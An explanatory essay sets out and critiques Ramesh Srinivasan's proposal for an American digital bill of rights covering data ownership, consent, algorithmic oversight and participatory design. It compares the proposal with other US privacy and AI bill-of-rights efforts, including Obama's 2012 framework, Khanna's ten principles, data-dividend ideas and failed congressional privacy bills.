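# Ramesh Srinivasan's proposal for a digital bill of rights and data ownership

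## Ramesh Srinivasan and the problem he wants new rights to solve

A digital bill of rights is a list of rights that people would hold against companies and governments in digital life. Its advocates usually want legislators to enact it. Ramesh Srinivasan, a professor of information studies at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), argued for an American one in his 2019 book *Beyond the Valley*, and he has since extended the argument to artificial intelligence. He wants people to have power over their data and a say in how engineers design the systems that use it.

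Srinivasan earned a degree in industrial engineering at Stanford in 1998, a master's at the MIT Media Lab in 2002 and a doctorate in design at Harvard in 2005, the year he joined UCLA. His research then took him away from Silicon Valley, and his curriculum vitae (Srinivasan, 2024) lists papers on internet authors in Kyrgyzstan, community radio in Bolivia, tribal museums, and rural networks in Mexico and Tanzania. According to his UCLA faculty page, *Ramesh Srinivasan*, he was a national surrogate (someone who speaks for a candidate) in Bernie Sanders's 2020 presidential campaign, and as of 2025 he informally advised Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat whom he had also interviewed for the book. In *The best books on Silicon Valley*, a January 2020 interview with Roell, he described the book as a mixture of conversations, his own fieldwork and other people's investigative journalism.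 Such material can show that a harm or an alternative exists, but it is weaker evidence of how common either one is.

### How he sees the data business

Srinivasan begins with terms of service, the contract people accept when they open an account with a company such as Google or Amazon. In *Beyond The Valley*, he admits that he has accepted such terms "without understanding exactly what I have given up". He adds that he has no means of thinking through the consequences for himself, let alone for other people in his networks. His concern about other people goes beyond the familiar complaint that nobody reads the fine print, because plainer wording might help a user understand the contract but would not entitle that user to agree on behalf of friends whose messages and photographs are stored in the same account.

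Once people have agreed, companies turn the data into profiles. In an October 2019 article, published just before the book, Srinivasan called mass surveillance "a feature" of corporations like Facebook, because their business depends on knowing people's intimate lives and steering their behaviour to hold their attention. A platform records what someone watches and skips, uses that record to predict what will keep them looking, shows it to them, and adds their response to the record. More time on the platform means more advertisements and more data for the next prediction. Srinivasan gave Roell the example of two people with similar backgrounds and politics who open YouTube and find completely different worlds. At scale, he said, the effect is "massive amounts of polarization". He offered no measurements to support that claim, but the rest of his diagnosis does not depend on it.

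Facebook and Google mostly keep data about their users and sell advertisers access to audiences selected with it, so his statement that these companies sell the data needs correcting. A right that covered only the sale of data would miss most of their business.

A few firms also decide what the systems do. The introduction to the book compares the platforms to private roads, fences and walls, which owners lay out so that people move in profitable directions. Users can choose among the paths but have no part in planning them. Srinivasan attributes much of this to training. He told Roell that engineers learn to make systems fast and efficient but learn little about the societies in which people will use them. His most serious example is Myanmar, where he says Facebook treated the Rohingya, a persecuted minority, as terrorists and treated the military that was committing genocide against them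 as a legitimate source. He thinks the company could have avoided this by working with people who knew the country, such as Southeast Asian human rights organisations.

Srinivasan also argues that taxpayers paid for much of the research behind the internet, while investors and executives took the gains. This argument supports the economic side of his programme better than it supports privacy rights. If the public paid for the early network, that is a reason for the public to share in the profits, but a tax could arrange that without changing who controls anybody's data.

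Srinivasan does not think any of this is inevitable, and he uses his fieldwork to describe alternatives. In Kenya he visited the team behind Ushahidi (Swahili for "testimony"), a non-profit platform that grew out of the election crisis of 2007. The government had shut down local television, so Kenyans sent in reports by text message, email and photograph, and the software put them on a shared map. According to Srinivasan, groups can install Ushahidi on their own servers, and the organisation pledges not to gather personal data. He has also visited southern Mexico regularly since 2016 to learn from indigenous communities that build their own digital networks. In his foreword to *Beyond the Valley*, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff (2019) argued that this travel was essential, because critics who study only the companies and their platforms end up making them still more central. The cases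 show that useful technology can run without advertising profiles. But they are small, as Srinivasan himself says, and a crisis map does not have to cover the costs of a worldwide search engine.

Srinivasan writes that the big companies have "without question, created value for their billions of users", and he told Roell that he uses Facebook, Twitter and Amazon himself. Because users would lose that value by leaving, he wants to change the terms on which they stay. He would put that burden on regulators, journalists and the industry's richest people before individual users.

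Srinivasan also does not trust companies to change the terms by themselves. He writes that Facebook volunteered in 2018 to follow the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in all its dealings, but that in the same year it worked with legislators and lobbyists to gut a law that stopped it from running facial recognition scans without users' consent.

### Cambridge Analytica as his example

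Srinivasan uses the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the 2016 presidential election to bring these complaints together. By his account, Donald Trump's campaign hired the firm to get access to illegally obtained Facebook data about 70.6 million Americans. The firm fed the data into psychometric models, which estimate personality traits. With the resulting profiles, it could target individual users with "dark posts" meant to sway opinion in Trump's favour. Nobody else could see these messages, so opponents and journalists could not answer them.

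How the firm got the data matters more for Srinivasan's argument than what it did afterwards. According to the MIT Press Reader's *How Data-Fueled Neurotargeting Could Kill Democracy*, hundreds of thousands of people opted into a survey, and the company then harvested information about a further 87 million of their connections without those people's knowledge or consent. (Srinivasan's lower figure counts only Americans.) For every person who opted in, the company took data from a hundred or more who had not agreed, which is his worry about "others in my networks" on a very large scale.

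The evidence for the second half of the story is much weaker. *Cambridge Analytica a redux*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, quotes *New York Times* reporting in which the firm's executives conceded that they never used psychological profiling in the Trump campaign. A dozen Republican consultants and former campaign aides, along with current and former employees, told the newspaper that the firm's ability to exploit personality profiles was exaggerated. On this evidence, the case is a good example of people losing control of their data, but a poor example of companies using data to control people's behavior.

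Srinivasan calls the affair "increasingly the norm", and his supporting case has the same weakness. It concerns i360, a data company owned by the Koch brothers, whose technology identified immigration as the issue that would move certain Republican voters. Srinivasan cites the company's boast about a Senate campaign in Tennessee: 3 million voter calls, 1.5 million doors knocked, $8.4 million of television advertising and 314,000 text messages. Those numbers measure how much the campaign did to reach voters, not whether any voter changed sides because of a profile.

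Srinivasan has a personal reason for thinking that Facebook's loose handling of data was ordinary practice. He told Roell that about ten years before the interview, he spent over an hour with Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder, who offered him Facebook data. This is only his recollection, but it fits his view that people at the company did not think they were doing anything wrong.

### What a right against a company requires

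The name "bill of rights" can mislead, because the first ten amendments to the US Constitution restrain government, not companies. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, so police generally need a warrant to search a phone, but it does not bind an app company that collects the same phone's location under its terms of service. Likewise, the First Amendment stops a city from punishing a lawful post but does not stop a platform from deleting it. Nelson and Lander argue in *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World* that Americans adopted the original to guard against a powerful new government and now need one to guard against powerful technologies. This parallel explains the purpose of a new bill of rights but gives it no legal force. Short of a constitutional amendment, rights against companies need legislation, which is why Khanna (2018), in *Facebook's and Google’s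 Breaches*, addressed his own call for an internet bill of rights to a gridlocked Congress.

As of December 2026, the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Bills failed in 2022 and 2024, and *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) quoted an expert who called the chance of passing one by the end of the year "vanishingly small". States have passed their own laws instead, and nearly half of them will have comprehensive consumer privacy laws by 2027, according to *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

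Passing a law is still not enough to make a right enforceable. Someone must have the power to bring a case when a company breaks the law, and the company must face a penalty if it loses. According to Solove's *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026), only the attorney general can enforce the law in most of these states, and fines typically run from $5,000 to $10,000. Many states also give a company 30 to 60 days to fix a violation. Most of the laws lack a private right of action, which lets a person sue a company directly, though California's has one for data security violations. Without it, a person cannot enforce their rights under the law if the attorney general sets aside their complaint.

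### Owning data and controlling its use

Data ownership is the idea that personal data belongs to the person it describes, who may then withhold it, license it or be paid for it. This payment is called data compensation or a data dividend. People can also have a say over how data is used without owning it. For example, a patient can have the right to see a medical file and limit who else sees it, even though the hospital owns the file. Owners who sell their data may lose any basis for objecting to its later use, whereas a right over use can still apply to whoever holds the data next, if the law provides for it.

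Tisne (2018), in *A bill of data rights is needed to protect freedom of expression*, calls data ownership "flawed" and would let people set conditions on how others use their data without having to own it. Part of his reason is inferred data, meaning facts about a person that a company predicts from other data, often data about other people. A company might infer that someone has an illness, for example, if they shop and travel like thousands of people who have it. Refusing consent does not help much here, because the company never needed that person to disclose the illness. Such cases lead some reformers to favour collective data governance, in which a community or the public as a whole makes rules on data instead of leaving each person to choose separately. For example, a town could vote on whether anyone may use facial recognition in its streets.

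When the choice does stay with the individual, much depends on the default. An opt-in rule bars a company from using data until the person agrees, while an opt-out rule allows it until the person objects. If a weather app wants to share its users' locations and a user never opens the settings, the app may share that user's location under an opt-out rule but not under an opt-in rule. According to Solove, most state laws let people opt out of targeted advertising, profiling and the sale of their data, and most require opt-in for sensitive data, though states disagree about what counts as sensitive.

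### Seeing inside a system, and helping to design it

Algorithmic transparency is a duty to disclose how an automated system works, what data it uses or what effects it has. *The Future of Silicon Valley*, an excerpt from the book, shows why it matters which of these a company must disclose. In it, Srinivasan retells reporting by ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, on COMPAS, a program that estimates for courts how likely a defendant is to offend again. Police in Florida arrested Brisha Borden, a Black eighteen-year-old, after she and a friend picked up a child's scooter and bicycle worth $80. Police also arrested Vernon Prater, a white forty-one-year-old who had served years in prison and had an armed robbery conviction, for shoplifting goods worth $86.35. COMPAS rated Borden a higher risk than Prater.

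One of the questions behind the scores is whether a defendant's parent ever went to jail or prison. A defendant who knew that could object to being judged on someone else's record. But a company could publish its full questionnaire without revealing whether the scores are wrong more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Finding that out requires comparing the scores with defendants' later behavior, as ProPublica's journalists did with data from Broward County.

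Disclosure also comes late, when the system is already running. Srinivasan would rather start earlier, with participatory design, in which the people who will use a technology or be affected by it help make it and share in the decisions. He asks what would happen if the most criminalised groups in the country helped to design the tools that courts and police use on them. He told Roell that they need not be engineers but "must have power" over the design and the audits. He saw only one other acceptable course for a predictive policing system that turns out to be racist: to ban or suspend it.

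## What his digital bill of rights would contain

Srinivasan has argued for a digital bill of rights since 2019 in a book, newspaper articles, interviews and an academic paper. Its contents vary between these sources, and he has not published it as a numbered list or a draft statute. He repeatedly calls for people to own their data, know how algorithms treat them, give real consent, and have a say in how engineers design technology.

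Just before *Beyond the Valley* came out, Srinivasan wrote that it "argues for a digital bill of rights" and said he had interviewed people including Senator Elizabeth Warren and the former attorney general Eric Holder. None of the 25 chapters on the contents page has that title, so readers have to put the rights together themselves. The book opens with "The Power of Data" and "The Social Contract", goes on to elections, work and universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), and later turns to Uganda, Kenya and Mexico. Srinivasan comes closest to summarizing the rights in the introduction, where he asks whether people who are going to turn their lives over to digital systems shouldn't "have power over how they are designed and profited from". His question covers design and money but leaves out privacy.

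He gave the idea a headline of its own in January 2020, with a *Guardian* op-ed called "Americans need a 'digital bill of rights'. Here's why". He listed its contents that June in a CNN op-ed with Rene Bermudez, "How Silicon Valley is putting our rights at risk", which UCLA (2020) announced as a case for "Dr. Srinivasan's Digital Bill of Rights". As UCLA quotes it, the list has four items:

- disclosure of what data companies collect about people, who collects it and why
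- public governance and auditing of algorithms, AI and facial recognition systems
- monetary compensation for the people whose data companies extract
- active antitrust investigations into big technology companies

Consent is missing from this list, and so is participation in design, unless "public governance" is meant to cover it.

### Owning data

Around the time of his 2017 book *Whose Global Village?*, Srinivasan told The Hindu, an Indian newspaper, that the problem for users of Facebook and Google was a loss of "sovereignty or control of data". By June 2020 he and Bermudez had moved from sovereignty, which is about who rules, to something closer to property, writing that people's data are "ours and no one else's". They justified this on non-economic grounds, calling data "traces of our human creativity, our relationships, and our lives".

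He took that thought further on the podcast of Andrew Yang, a 2020 presidential candidate who wants the law to treat data as property. The description of the episode, *Planned obsolescence, digital bill of rights, & regulating tech companies*, lists "data as an expression of life force" among the topics, and Srinivasan repeats the phrase on his website. The phrase suggests that data is part of a person's life, which seems hard to reconcile with selling it.

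In *A new social contract for technology* (2022), Srinivasan and Dipayan Ghosh (who had earlier worked on privacy policy at Facebook) tried to set out the idea more formally. They argue that digital rights must go beyond treating data as property and recognise it as an extension of a person's agency and dignity, though they also support data compensation. In February 2026, Srinivasan and Emily Jacobi, a founder of the non-profit Digital Democracy, wrote an op-ed demanding "democratic control over data" and informed consent, and objecting to surveillance without compensation.

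Dignity and payment are compatible if the payment does not buy the data outright. If a fitness app records a woman's heartbeat for a year and she owns the record as she owns a bicycle, she can sell it for $20, and the buyer may then pass it to an insurer without asking her. If the record is an extension of her, the company might still owe her money for using it, as an employer owes wages, but she would keep her right to object to what happens next. The wording of the CNN op-ed favours this second reading. Srinivasan and Bermudez tie compensation to the "billions of dollars" that investors and executives make from data, which sounds like a claim to a share of the profits, and they do not describe a market in which each person names a price.

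Democratic control is harder to reconcile with "no one else's". If a town voted to let a hospital pool its residents' medical records for research and one resident refused, ownership would let her keep her record out, but under democratic control the majority could overrule her. Srinivasan has not said which should prevail, although his remarks to Yang lean towards the group. UCLA quotes him as saying that people should decide the future of data, AI and surveillance "in the collective interest". The "ours" of 2020 is also plural, so a community could claim it as easily as an individual. On balance, he seems to want control over data more than legal title to it, which makes "ownership" a somewhat misleading name for the demand.

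Taken alone, the objection to surveillance without compensation implies that surveillance would be fine if the company paid. Srinivasan and Jacobi avoid this implication only because they also demand informed consent.

Under Srinivasan's proposal, the companies that profit from data would have to pay, but he doesn't specify the rate, who would collect the money, whether everyone would get the same amount, or who would act if a company refused. His paper with Ghosh puts universal basic income programmes alongside data compensation, which suggests that a common fund could pay everyone without pricing each person's clicks. That might be easier to run, but it would look a lot like a tax on the industry, and people wouldn't need to own any data to receive the money.

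### Opening the algorithms to the public

Srinivasan uses transparency to mean public oversight of algorithms as well as disclosure. Under the CNN list, companies would have to tell people what data they hold, and algorithms would be subject to auditing and "public governance". An auditor can examine a system that ranks job applicants and report that it marks down older people, while a body that governs the system can order the company to fix it.

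Srinivasan and Bermudez use fact-checking to explain why disclosure alone would not satisfy them. Facebook insists that its fact-checkers are certified by a network run by Poynter, a journalism institute. But according to the op-ed, the company's engineers and executives still have the final say on what counts as truth on the platform. Publishing the fact-checkers' rules would not change that. Srinivasan and Bermudez compare the hidden decisions behind social media feeds to the hidden programming in software that technology companies sell to police departments.

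The comparison shows that both kinds of system are secret but leaves out an important difference between them. A city council can reasonably govern the software its own police use, and can end its use. A public body that governed which posts Facebook treats as true would be a government agency ruling on speech, which the First Amendment exists to prevent. Srinivasan asks for public governance of both but does not say whether the same institution should do it.

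The title of the Yang episode also mentions regulating technology companies as public utilities, which suggests a possible answer. A utility is typically a natural monopoly, a business such as water supply in which one provider can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Governments usually let the monopoly stand and appoint a commission to supervise its prices and service. Such a commission could demand records and issue orders, so it is the best candidate for the missing enforcer. Srinivasan and Ghosh also support utility-style regulation, along with "radical transparency" and antitrust enforcement. These demands are in some tension, because antitrust law tries to restore competition while utility regulation assumes that competition will not work. A government could do both, for example by separating Amazon's own shops from its marketplace and then supervising the marketplace, but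 it would have to decide which parts of each company are natural monopolies.

Other versions of the bill of rights deal with speech directly. According to PBS SoCal's *Beyond Silicon Valley*, Srinivasan's goals in late 2020 included privacy and anti-surveillance measures, limits on AI and facial recognition, and reform of Section 230. That federal provision protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so someone defamed in a post can sue its author but generally not the platform. It is unclear from the stated goal whether he would remove this protection or only narrow it.

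In February 2021, according to Ramesh Srinivasan's website, the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman endorsed his suggestion that the country soon needs a digital bill of rights. Friedman wanted the law to weigh free expression against the harm done by algorithms that spread hatred and falsehoods. His endorsement was valuable publicity for the name, but it addressed only what algorithms spread, and a law that achieved what he described could leave every company's data collection unchanged.

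Of the programme's proposals, only those on Section 230 and antitrust already have someone who could enforce them. If Congress narrowed the platforms' protection under Section 230, injured people could sue them. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can already bring antitrust cases, but nobody has a comparable role in the public governance of algorithms.

### Consent

In the *Guardian* op-ed, Srinivasan justified this demand by arguing that privacy protects human agency, "our capacity to hold power over our own lives", as well as secrets. On that view, even someone with nothing to hide loses some of that power if a company uses their history to decide which news or job adverts they see.

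Srinivasan and Ghosh want consumer privacy rights with, in a common summary of their paper, "opt-out as default". This phrase can describe two opposite rules for what a company must do before it uses people's data. It may mean an ordinary opt-out rule, like the one most state laws apply to targeted advertising. Or it may mean that everybody starts out opted out, which amounts to an opt-in rule. Suppose 1,000 people subscribe to a streaming service that wants to sell their viewing records, and only 50 of them open the privacy settings. The company can sell the records of at least 950 people under the first rule, but at most 50 under the second.

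The paper's abstract does not settle the matter. Srinivasan's other writing suggests the stricter rule, because he complains that people accept terms they do not understand, and a person who never opened the settings has understood even less. The demand for informed consent in the 2026 op-ed also suggests it, but he wrote that four years later with a different co-author, so it is not conclusive evidence of what he and Ghosh meant.

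"Informed consent" comes from medicine, where a doctor must explain the risks of an operation before the patient agrees to it. Here, the company that wants the data would have the corresponding duty. Srinivasan leaves the practical terms open, including whether people could withdraw their consent later and who would judge whether an explanation was good enough. The most important omission is whether a company could close the account of anyone who refuses. Srinivasan says he accepts terms he does not understand because he values the services. If refusing meant losing his account, he would presumably keep accepting them, however clearly the company explained them. His right to consent would therefore also need a rule that people who refuse can keep the service.

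### A say in design

This demand has the deepest roots in Srinivasan's research. In *Beyond the Valley* he calls on people to "recognize ourselves, the users, as potential designers". The publisher's description of the book extends that call to people whom companies now exclude from decisions about how technologies work, who profits from them and who is put under surveillance.

His earlier academic work gives some idea of what these people would decide. A database needs an ontology, a scheme of categories for sorting its contents. Srinivasan argued that the schemes in common use reflect Western habits of thought, and he proposed "fluid ontologies" that engineers would create together with the communities concerned. For example, a museum might catalogue a ceremonial object by material and date, while the people who made it might care most about who is allowed to see it. If the database has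 no field for that, the museum's staff cannot record the rule, let alone follow it. The community therefore needs to join the project before the engineers fix the categories.

He has also tried to measure what happens when people get the tools. For a 2012 article, *Rethinking Digital Cultures and Divides*, he spent two years comparing two villages in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India. Members of one village, where most people could not read, received video cameras, while the other village relied on its traditional spoken meetings. He found that the cameras helped the first village build consensus and act together, but with only one village on each side, other differences between them could have contributed to the result. The villagers also used cameras that others had designed, so the study supports giving people tools more directly than it supports involving them in making the tools.

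The phone networks of Oaxaca, in southern Mexico, come closer to meeting the full demand. Indigenous leaders, hackers and activists founded Telecomunicaciones Indígenas Comunitarias (TIC) in 2012 in a region where commercial phone companies had long failed to invest. It serves more than sixty communities. Each community owns its cell tower, and residents can call each other locally and across regions for a fraction of the commercial price. Local assemblies govern the network according to *comunalidad*, an Oaxacan philosophy of collective life. Srinivasan visited several of these communities, including Santa María Yaviche in the Sierra Juárez mountains, and has since written an article about the network with the phrase "Reimagines Indigenous Rights" in its title.

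Ushahidi, the Kenyan mapping platform, gives people a more limited say. Its developers write the software, and any group can use it for a problem that local people have identified. People have used it after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti and the 2011 tsunami in Japan, during the Syrian civil war, and for a site where women report sexual harassment. A former director of product management told Srinivasan that people in Silicon Valley, by contrast, feel an urge "to create technologies to solve what they see as problems". However, someone who texts a report to Ushahidi does not get a vote on how the map works, as a member of an Oaxacan assembly does on the phone network.

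Neither case involves a right against a company. The Oaxacan communities built their own network because no phone company had come. This works for a few dozen communities with assemblies that already meet, but it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for Facebook, whose users live all over the world and mostly never meet. Srinivasan does not say whether users would elect representatives to its board or whether those representatives could veto a product, and a law would have to specify both. He is most definite about police technology, where he wants the affected communities to have power over both design and audits. In that case, the law could place the duty on the police department as the buyer.

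A government could also help people own their technology, which would avoid having to force companies to share control. The book's introduction mentions digital cooperatives and worker councils as promising examples, and Srinivasan and Ghosh want public support for cooperatives. This may be the most workable form of the demand, but it would do little for people who stay on the big platforms.

### Schneider's criticism and the later paper

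Nathan Schneider (2019), a media scholar at the University of Colorado Boulder, reviewed *Beyond the Valley* for *Times Higher Education*. Srinivasan had interviewed him about cooperative start-ups for the book. Schneider thought its global outlook was "sorely needed", but he counted 16 chapters of largely American critique before the book focuses on other countries, and fewer than 100 of its more than 300 pages on international examples. He also wrote that the book leaves to others the "sophisticated proposals" needed to loosen Silicon Valley's hold.

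That seems right about the book, since Srinivasan had to spell out so much of the bill of rights in later articles. The 2022 paper partly answers the criticism. Schneider had also found the book lacking in "theoretical acuity", and in the paper Srinivasan and Ghosh offer a theory. Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau explained political authority as a contract in which people accept a government in return for protection or a share in making the laws. Srinivasan and Ghosh extend this idea from states to technology corporations, arguing that the corporations now do some of the governing in digital life and so owe the people they govern something in return.

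Social contract theory suits Srinivasan's complaint about terms of service. Each company writes its own terms, and a user can only accept them or leave. A social contract would set terms for everyone through politics. It would also bind states as well as companies, which matters because the two work together. In a notice for a talk by Srinivasan, CITS at the University of California, Santa Barbara, wrote that most big technology companies have close relationships with the US government and assist in surveillance programmes that access their users' data. A right that stopped a company from misusing a person's messages would protect that person much less if a government agency could simply ask the company for them.

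The analogy is weak in one respect, however, because users cannot remove a company's managers. Citizens can vote a government out, and Locke thought they could overthrow one that broke its side of the bargain. Users would need either the state to enforce the contract, in which case they would rely mainly on the old contract between citizens and the state, or votes inside the company, which raises the unanswered questions about design again.

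The paper proposes more than the CNN op-ed does and better explains why its proposals belong together. However, it offers principles and policies, and a legislator would still have to choose a regulator, set the penalties and decide whether people could sue. Schneider's objection is weaker than it was in 2019, but it still applies to how the rights would be enforced.

### From platforms to AI companies

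Srinivasan has been working with legislators in several states, including California, on AI rights and regulation. This is practical while Congress is stuck, and a state law would at least have an attorney general to enforce it. In 2019 he wrote mainly about Facebook, Google and Amazon. UCLA reports that at Web Summit Qatar in 2026, on a panel with the economist Yanis Varoufakis, he criticised technologies that "treat human beings as data" and intelligence as pattern matching. He also raised AI's consumption of water, energy and rare minerals, which none of his 2020 lists had addressed.

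Srinivasan returned to elections in his most recent remarks, a November 2026 interview with the news site CalMatters for *Artificial intelligence flourished in California election advertising — and divided voters* (Amos, 2026). Campaigns nationwide had spent more than $137 million on AI-generated advertisements by mid-October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project, and Republican groups accounted for about 80% of the messages. Srinivasan agreed that "AI slop" was almost everywhere, but he was more concerned about the use of AI for something close to propaganda. He called for more oversight of social media platforms and AI companies, particularly, in UCLA's summary, of how they collect personal data and use it to target voters with tailored content.

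His four demands would help with some of this. Disclosure could show a voter which facts about her led a campaign to send her a message, and an opt-in rule could stop the campaign from using those facts without asking. Compensation would do very little, since paying her for her data would not make a message less misleading. Rights over data also would not cover every advertisement that Amos describes. One showed Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, as Batman, and a campaign can send a video like that to everyone in the city without knowing anything about them.

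## How it compares with other American proposals

Srinivasan's proposal followed other American bills of rights for digital life. The Obama administration published one for consumer privacy in 2012, and Khanna published another in 2018, a year before *Beyond the Valley*. Some reformers would rather have companies pay for data as they pay for land or labour. Others are more concerned with how automated systems use data to make decisions than with who holds it.

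### Rights over the use of data

In February 2012 the Obama White House proposed a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights with seven principles. People would have some control over what companies collect about them, and could see and correct it. Companies would explain their practices clearly, collect no more than they needed, keep the data secure and be accountable for following the principles. They would use data only in ways that fit the context in which people provided it, so a pharmacy that took a customer's address to deliver medicine could not sell it to an insurer. The administration wanted Congress to enact the principles. Meanwhile, companies and privacy advocates would negotiate codes of conduct, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would act against any company that adopted a code and broke it. The White House released a draft bill in 2015, but Congress never passed it.

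Khanna began his Internet Bill of Rights in April 2018, when Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic leader in the House, asked him for a set of principles. Consumer groups and Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, helped him arrive at ten. He wants Americans to have:

1. knowledge of the data companies collect about them, and access to it, in plain language
2. an opt-in choice before companies collect or share it, without relentless prompts
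3. correction or deletion of inaccurate data, as far as the First Amendment allows
4. secure storage, and timely notice of a breach
5. the ability to move their data, including their network of friends, to another platform
6. net neutrality, which stops internet providers from blocking, slowing or unfairly favouring particular content
7. internet access without the collection of data that the service does not need
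8. a choice of affordable internet providers with clear prices
9. protection from exploitation and unfair discrimination based on their data
10. good cybersecurity from companies that hold their data, with legal responsibility for those that fall short

Khanna told Angwin (2022), the editor of the news site The Markup, why he had gone further than Obama. He called the earlier framework a good start, but said that after Cambridge Analytica "just having the right to know" what happens to one's data "seemed insufficient", because a company can still build a profile of someone and use it to manipulate that person. He wanted opt-in consent, a rule against using data in ways the core service does not need, and something like a fiduciary duty for companies, similar to a lawyer's duty to act in a client's interest.

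Khanna's description is a little unfair to Obama's version, which already included individual control and limits on collection. The clearer difference is that Obama's principles let companies offer whatever choices suited the situation, while Khanna would forbid collection until the person agrees. When Angwin objected that websites can pester people into clicking "accept", Khanna conceded that opt-in consent is not enough by itself but still thought it necessary.

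Khanna and Srinivasan agree on disclosure and consent, and both defend privacy as a protection for human agency. Khanna writes "It's your data", but he uses the phrase to justify moving the data to another network, and none of his ten points would require companies to pay for data or give users any part in design. His list does cover breach notices and portability, which are missing from Srinivasan's CNN list and would be much easier to write into a statute. The two men knew each other's work, but that does not show that either took a particular right from the other.

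Seventeen consumer and civil rights groups were more definite about enforcement than either man. Their framework, the Consumer Federation of America's *Privacy and Digital Rights for All*, would create a federal data protection agency and let people sue without proving any harm beyond the violation itself. It would also ban "take it or leave it" terms and stop companies from charging more to people who refuse to give up their privacy. Srinivasan left open whether a company may close the account of someone who refuses, and the framework settles that question.

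### Data as property or labour

Yang proposed making data a property right during his presidential campaign. People could learn what companies hold about them, refuse further collection, and delete their data or take it elsewhere. Anyone who chose to share their data would receive part of the money it earned. In June 2020 he launched the Data Dividend Project, which aimed to sign up large numbers of people and bargain with companies for payment on their behalf, using rights that Californians had recently gained under state law. Yang's better-known Freedom Dividend would give every adult $1,000 a month, funded partly by a new value-added tax, whether or not they shared any data.

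Eric Posner, a law professor, and Glen Weyl, an economist, compare data to labour in their book *Radical Markets* (2018). People produce data when they tag a photograph or correct a translation, and companies use it to train AI that may later do those people's jobs. Posner and Weyl want companies to pay people for this work. Since no single user can bargain with Google, they propose data unions, whose members could strike by withholding their data together.

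Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, had already argued in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013) that people should be paid for their data. He wants computer systems to record where data came from, so that a translator would receive a small sum whenever a program used her sentences. Lanier and Weyl later proposed organisations that would negotiate terms for their members, collect the royalties and owe the members a duty of loyalty.

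Srinivasan shares the complaint that companies get rich on something they do not pay for. The labour version suits him better than the property version, because people who are paid for work do not give up their right to object. But both versions pay people according to what their data is worth to a buyer. A translator's corrections might be worth a lot and a pensioner's holiday photographs almost nothing. Paying on that basis fits badly with Srinivasan's view of data as traces of people's relationships and lives. An equal payment to everyone would fit better. A public "AI dividend" may be a similar idea. Abdul El Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November 2026, campaigned on one, according to Marwick's *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* (2026).

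### Rights against automated decisions

In October 2021, Eric Lander, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Alondra Nelson, a deputy director there, used an article in *WIRED* to call for a bill of rights. They wanted it to protect people from the harm AI systems do when they help decide who gets a job, a loan or medical treatment. One of their examples was a health care algorithm that underrated the severity of kidney disease in African Americans and so kept some from getting transplants. Owning their medical records would not have helped those patients, because the fault was in how the algorithm scored them.

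Nelson and Lander suggested four possible rights. People would know when and how AI influences a decision that affects their civil rights. They would be free from AI that nobody has carefully audited, and from pervasive or discriminatory surveillance at home, in the community and at work. If an algorithm harmed them, they would have "meaningful recourse". Nelson and Lander also suggested that the federal government could begin without Congress by refusing to buy products that violate these rights and requiring its contractors to respect them.

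Their office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights a year later, in October 2022. It has five principles:

- safe and effective systems, which developers test before release and monitor afterwards
- protection from discrimination by algorithms
- data privacy, including limits on collection and meaningful consent
- notice that an automated system is in use, with an explanation of its result
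- a human alternative, so that people can opt out where appropriate and have a person review mistakes

The Blueprint was guidance and created no legal rights. A job applicant rejected by a hiring program could quote it in a letter to the employer but could not sue under it. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration removed the Blueprint from the White House website, though the National Archives still has it in its copy of the Biden site. Trump had to revoke Biden's 2023 executive order on AI to end its effect, but the Blueprint had imposed no duties for him to repeal.

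State politicians have continued to use the name "AI bill of rights." New York legislators have introduced a "New York artificial intelligence bill of rights" with much the same protections as the Blueprint. In December 2025 Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed an AI bill of rights that focused more on chatbots. The bill that followed would have let people know whether they were talking to a machine and given parents control over their children's use of AI companions. The two states' proposals have little in common beyond the title, so a politician's support for an "AI bill of rights" is weak evidence that the politician agrees with Srinivasan.

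### Privacy bills in Congress

Members of Congress introduced many privacy bills in 2019 and 2020, none of which passed. The bills differed on whether consent should be opt-in or opt-out. Representative Anna Eshoo's Online Privacy Act and Senator Edward Markey's Privacy Bill of Rights Act would have required opt-in consent, as would Senator Maria Cantwell's Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act, which also let people sue. Senators Ron Wyden and Marsha Blackburn proposed opt-out bills. According to the Knight Institute's *How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law*, none of the bills declared personal data to be property, but almost all borrowed the structure of property law by letting each person control their own data and sign that control away.

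The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) came closest to becoming law. A House committee approved it by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022, according to the podcast Technically Optimistic (2024), but it never reached the House floor. K&L Gates' *Is America Finally Getting a National Data Privacy Law* (2026) attributes the failure to disputes over consent, the right to sue and preemption (whether the federal law would override state laws on the same subject). Eshoo, whose state of California had the strongest law, said on the podcast that a federal law "should be a floor and not a ceiling".

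Its successor, the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA), failed in 2024 before the full committee could vote. Brookings' *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round of federal privacy legislation* describes how the bill's Republican sponsor dropped a civil rights provision to satisfy members of her own party and lost the support of Democrats and civil society groups as a result.

House Republicans tried again in April 2026 with the SECURE Data Act. The bill would override any state law that "relates to" its provisions and leave enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general (Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, *SECURE Data Act*, 2026). At a June hearing, Representative Frank Pallone, a Democrat, objected that Californians would lose the power to delete their data from all data brokers in one step. Some Republicans also had doubts, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised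 at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Kat Cammack wanted "a blatant opt-in" before companies share data, and Cliff Bentz admitted that he scrolls quickly through policies and clicks "yes", as Srinivasan admits doing in his book.

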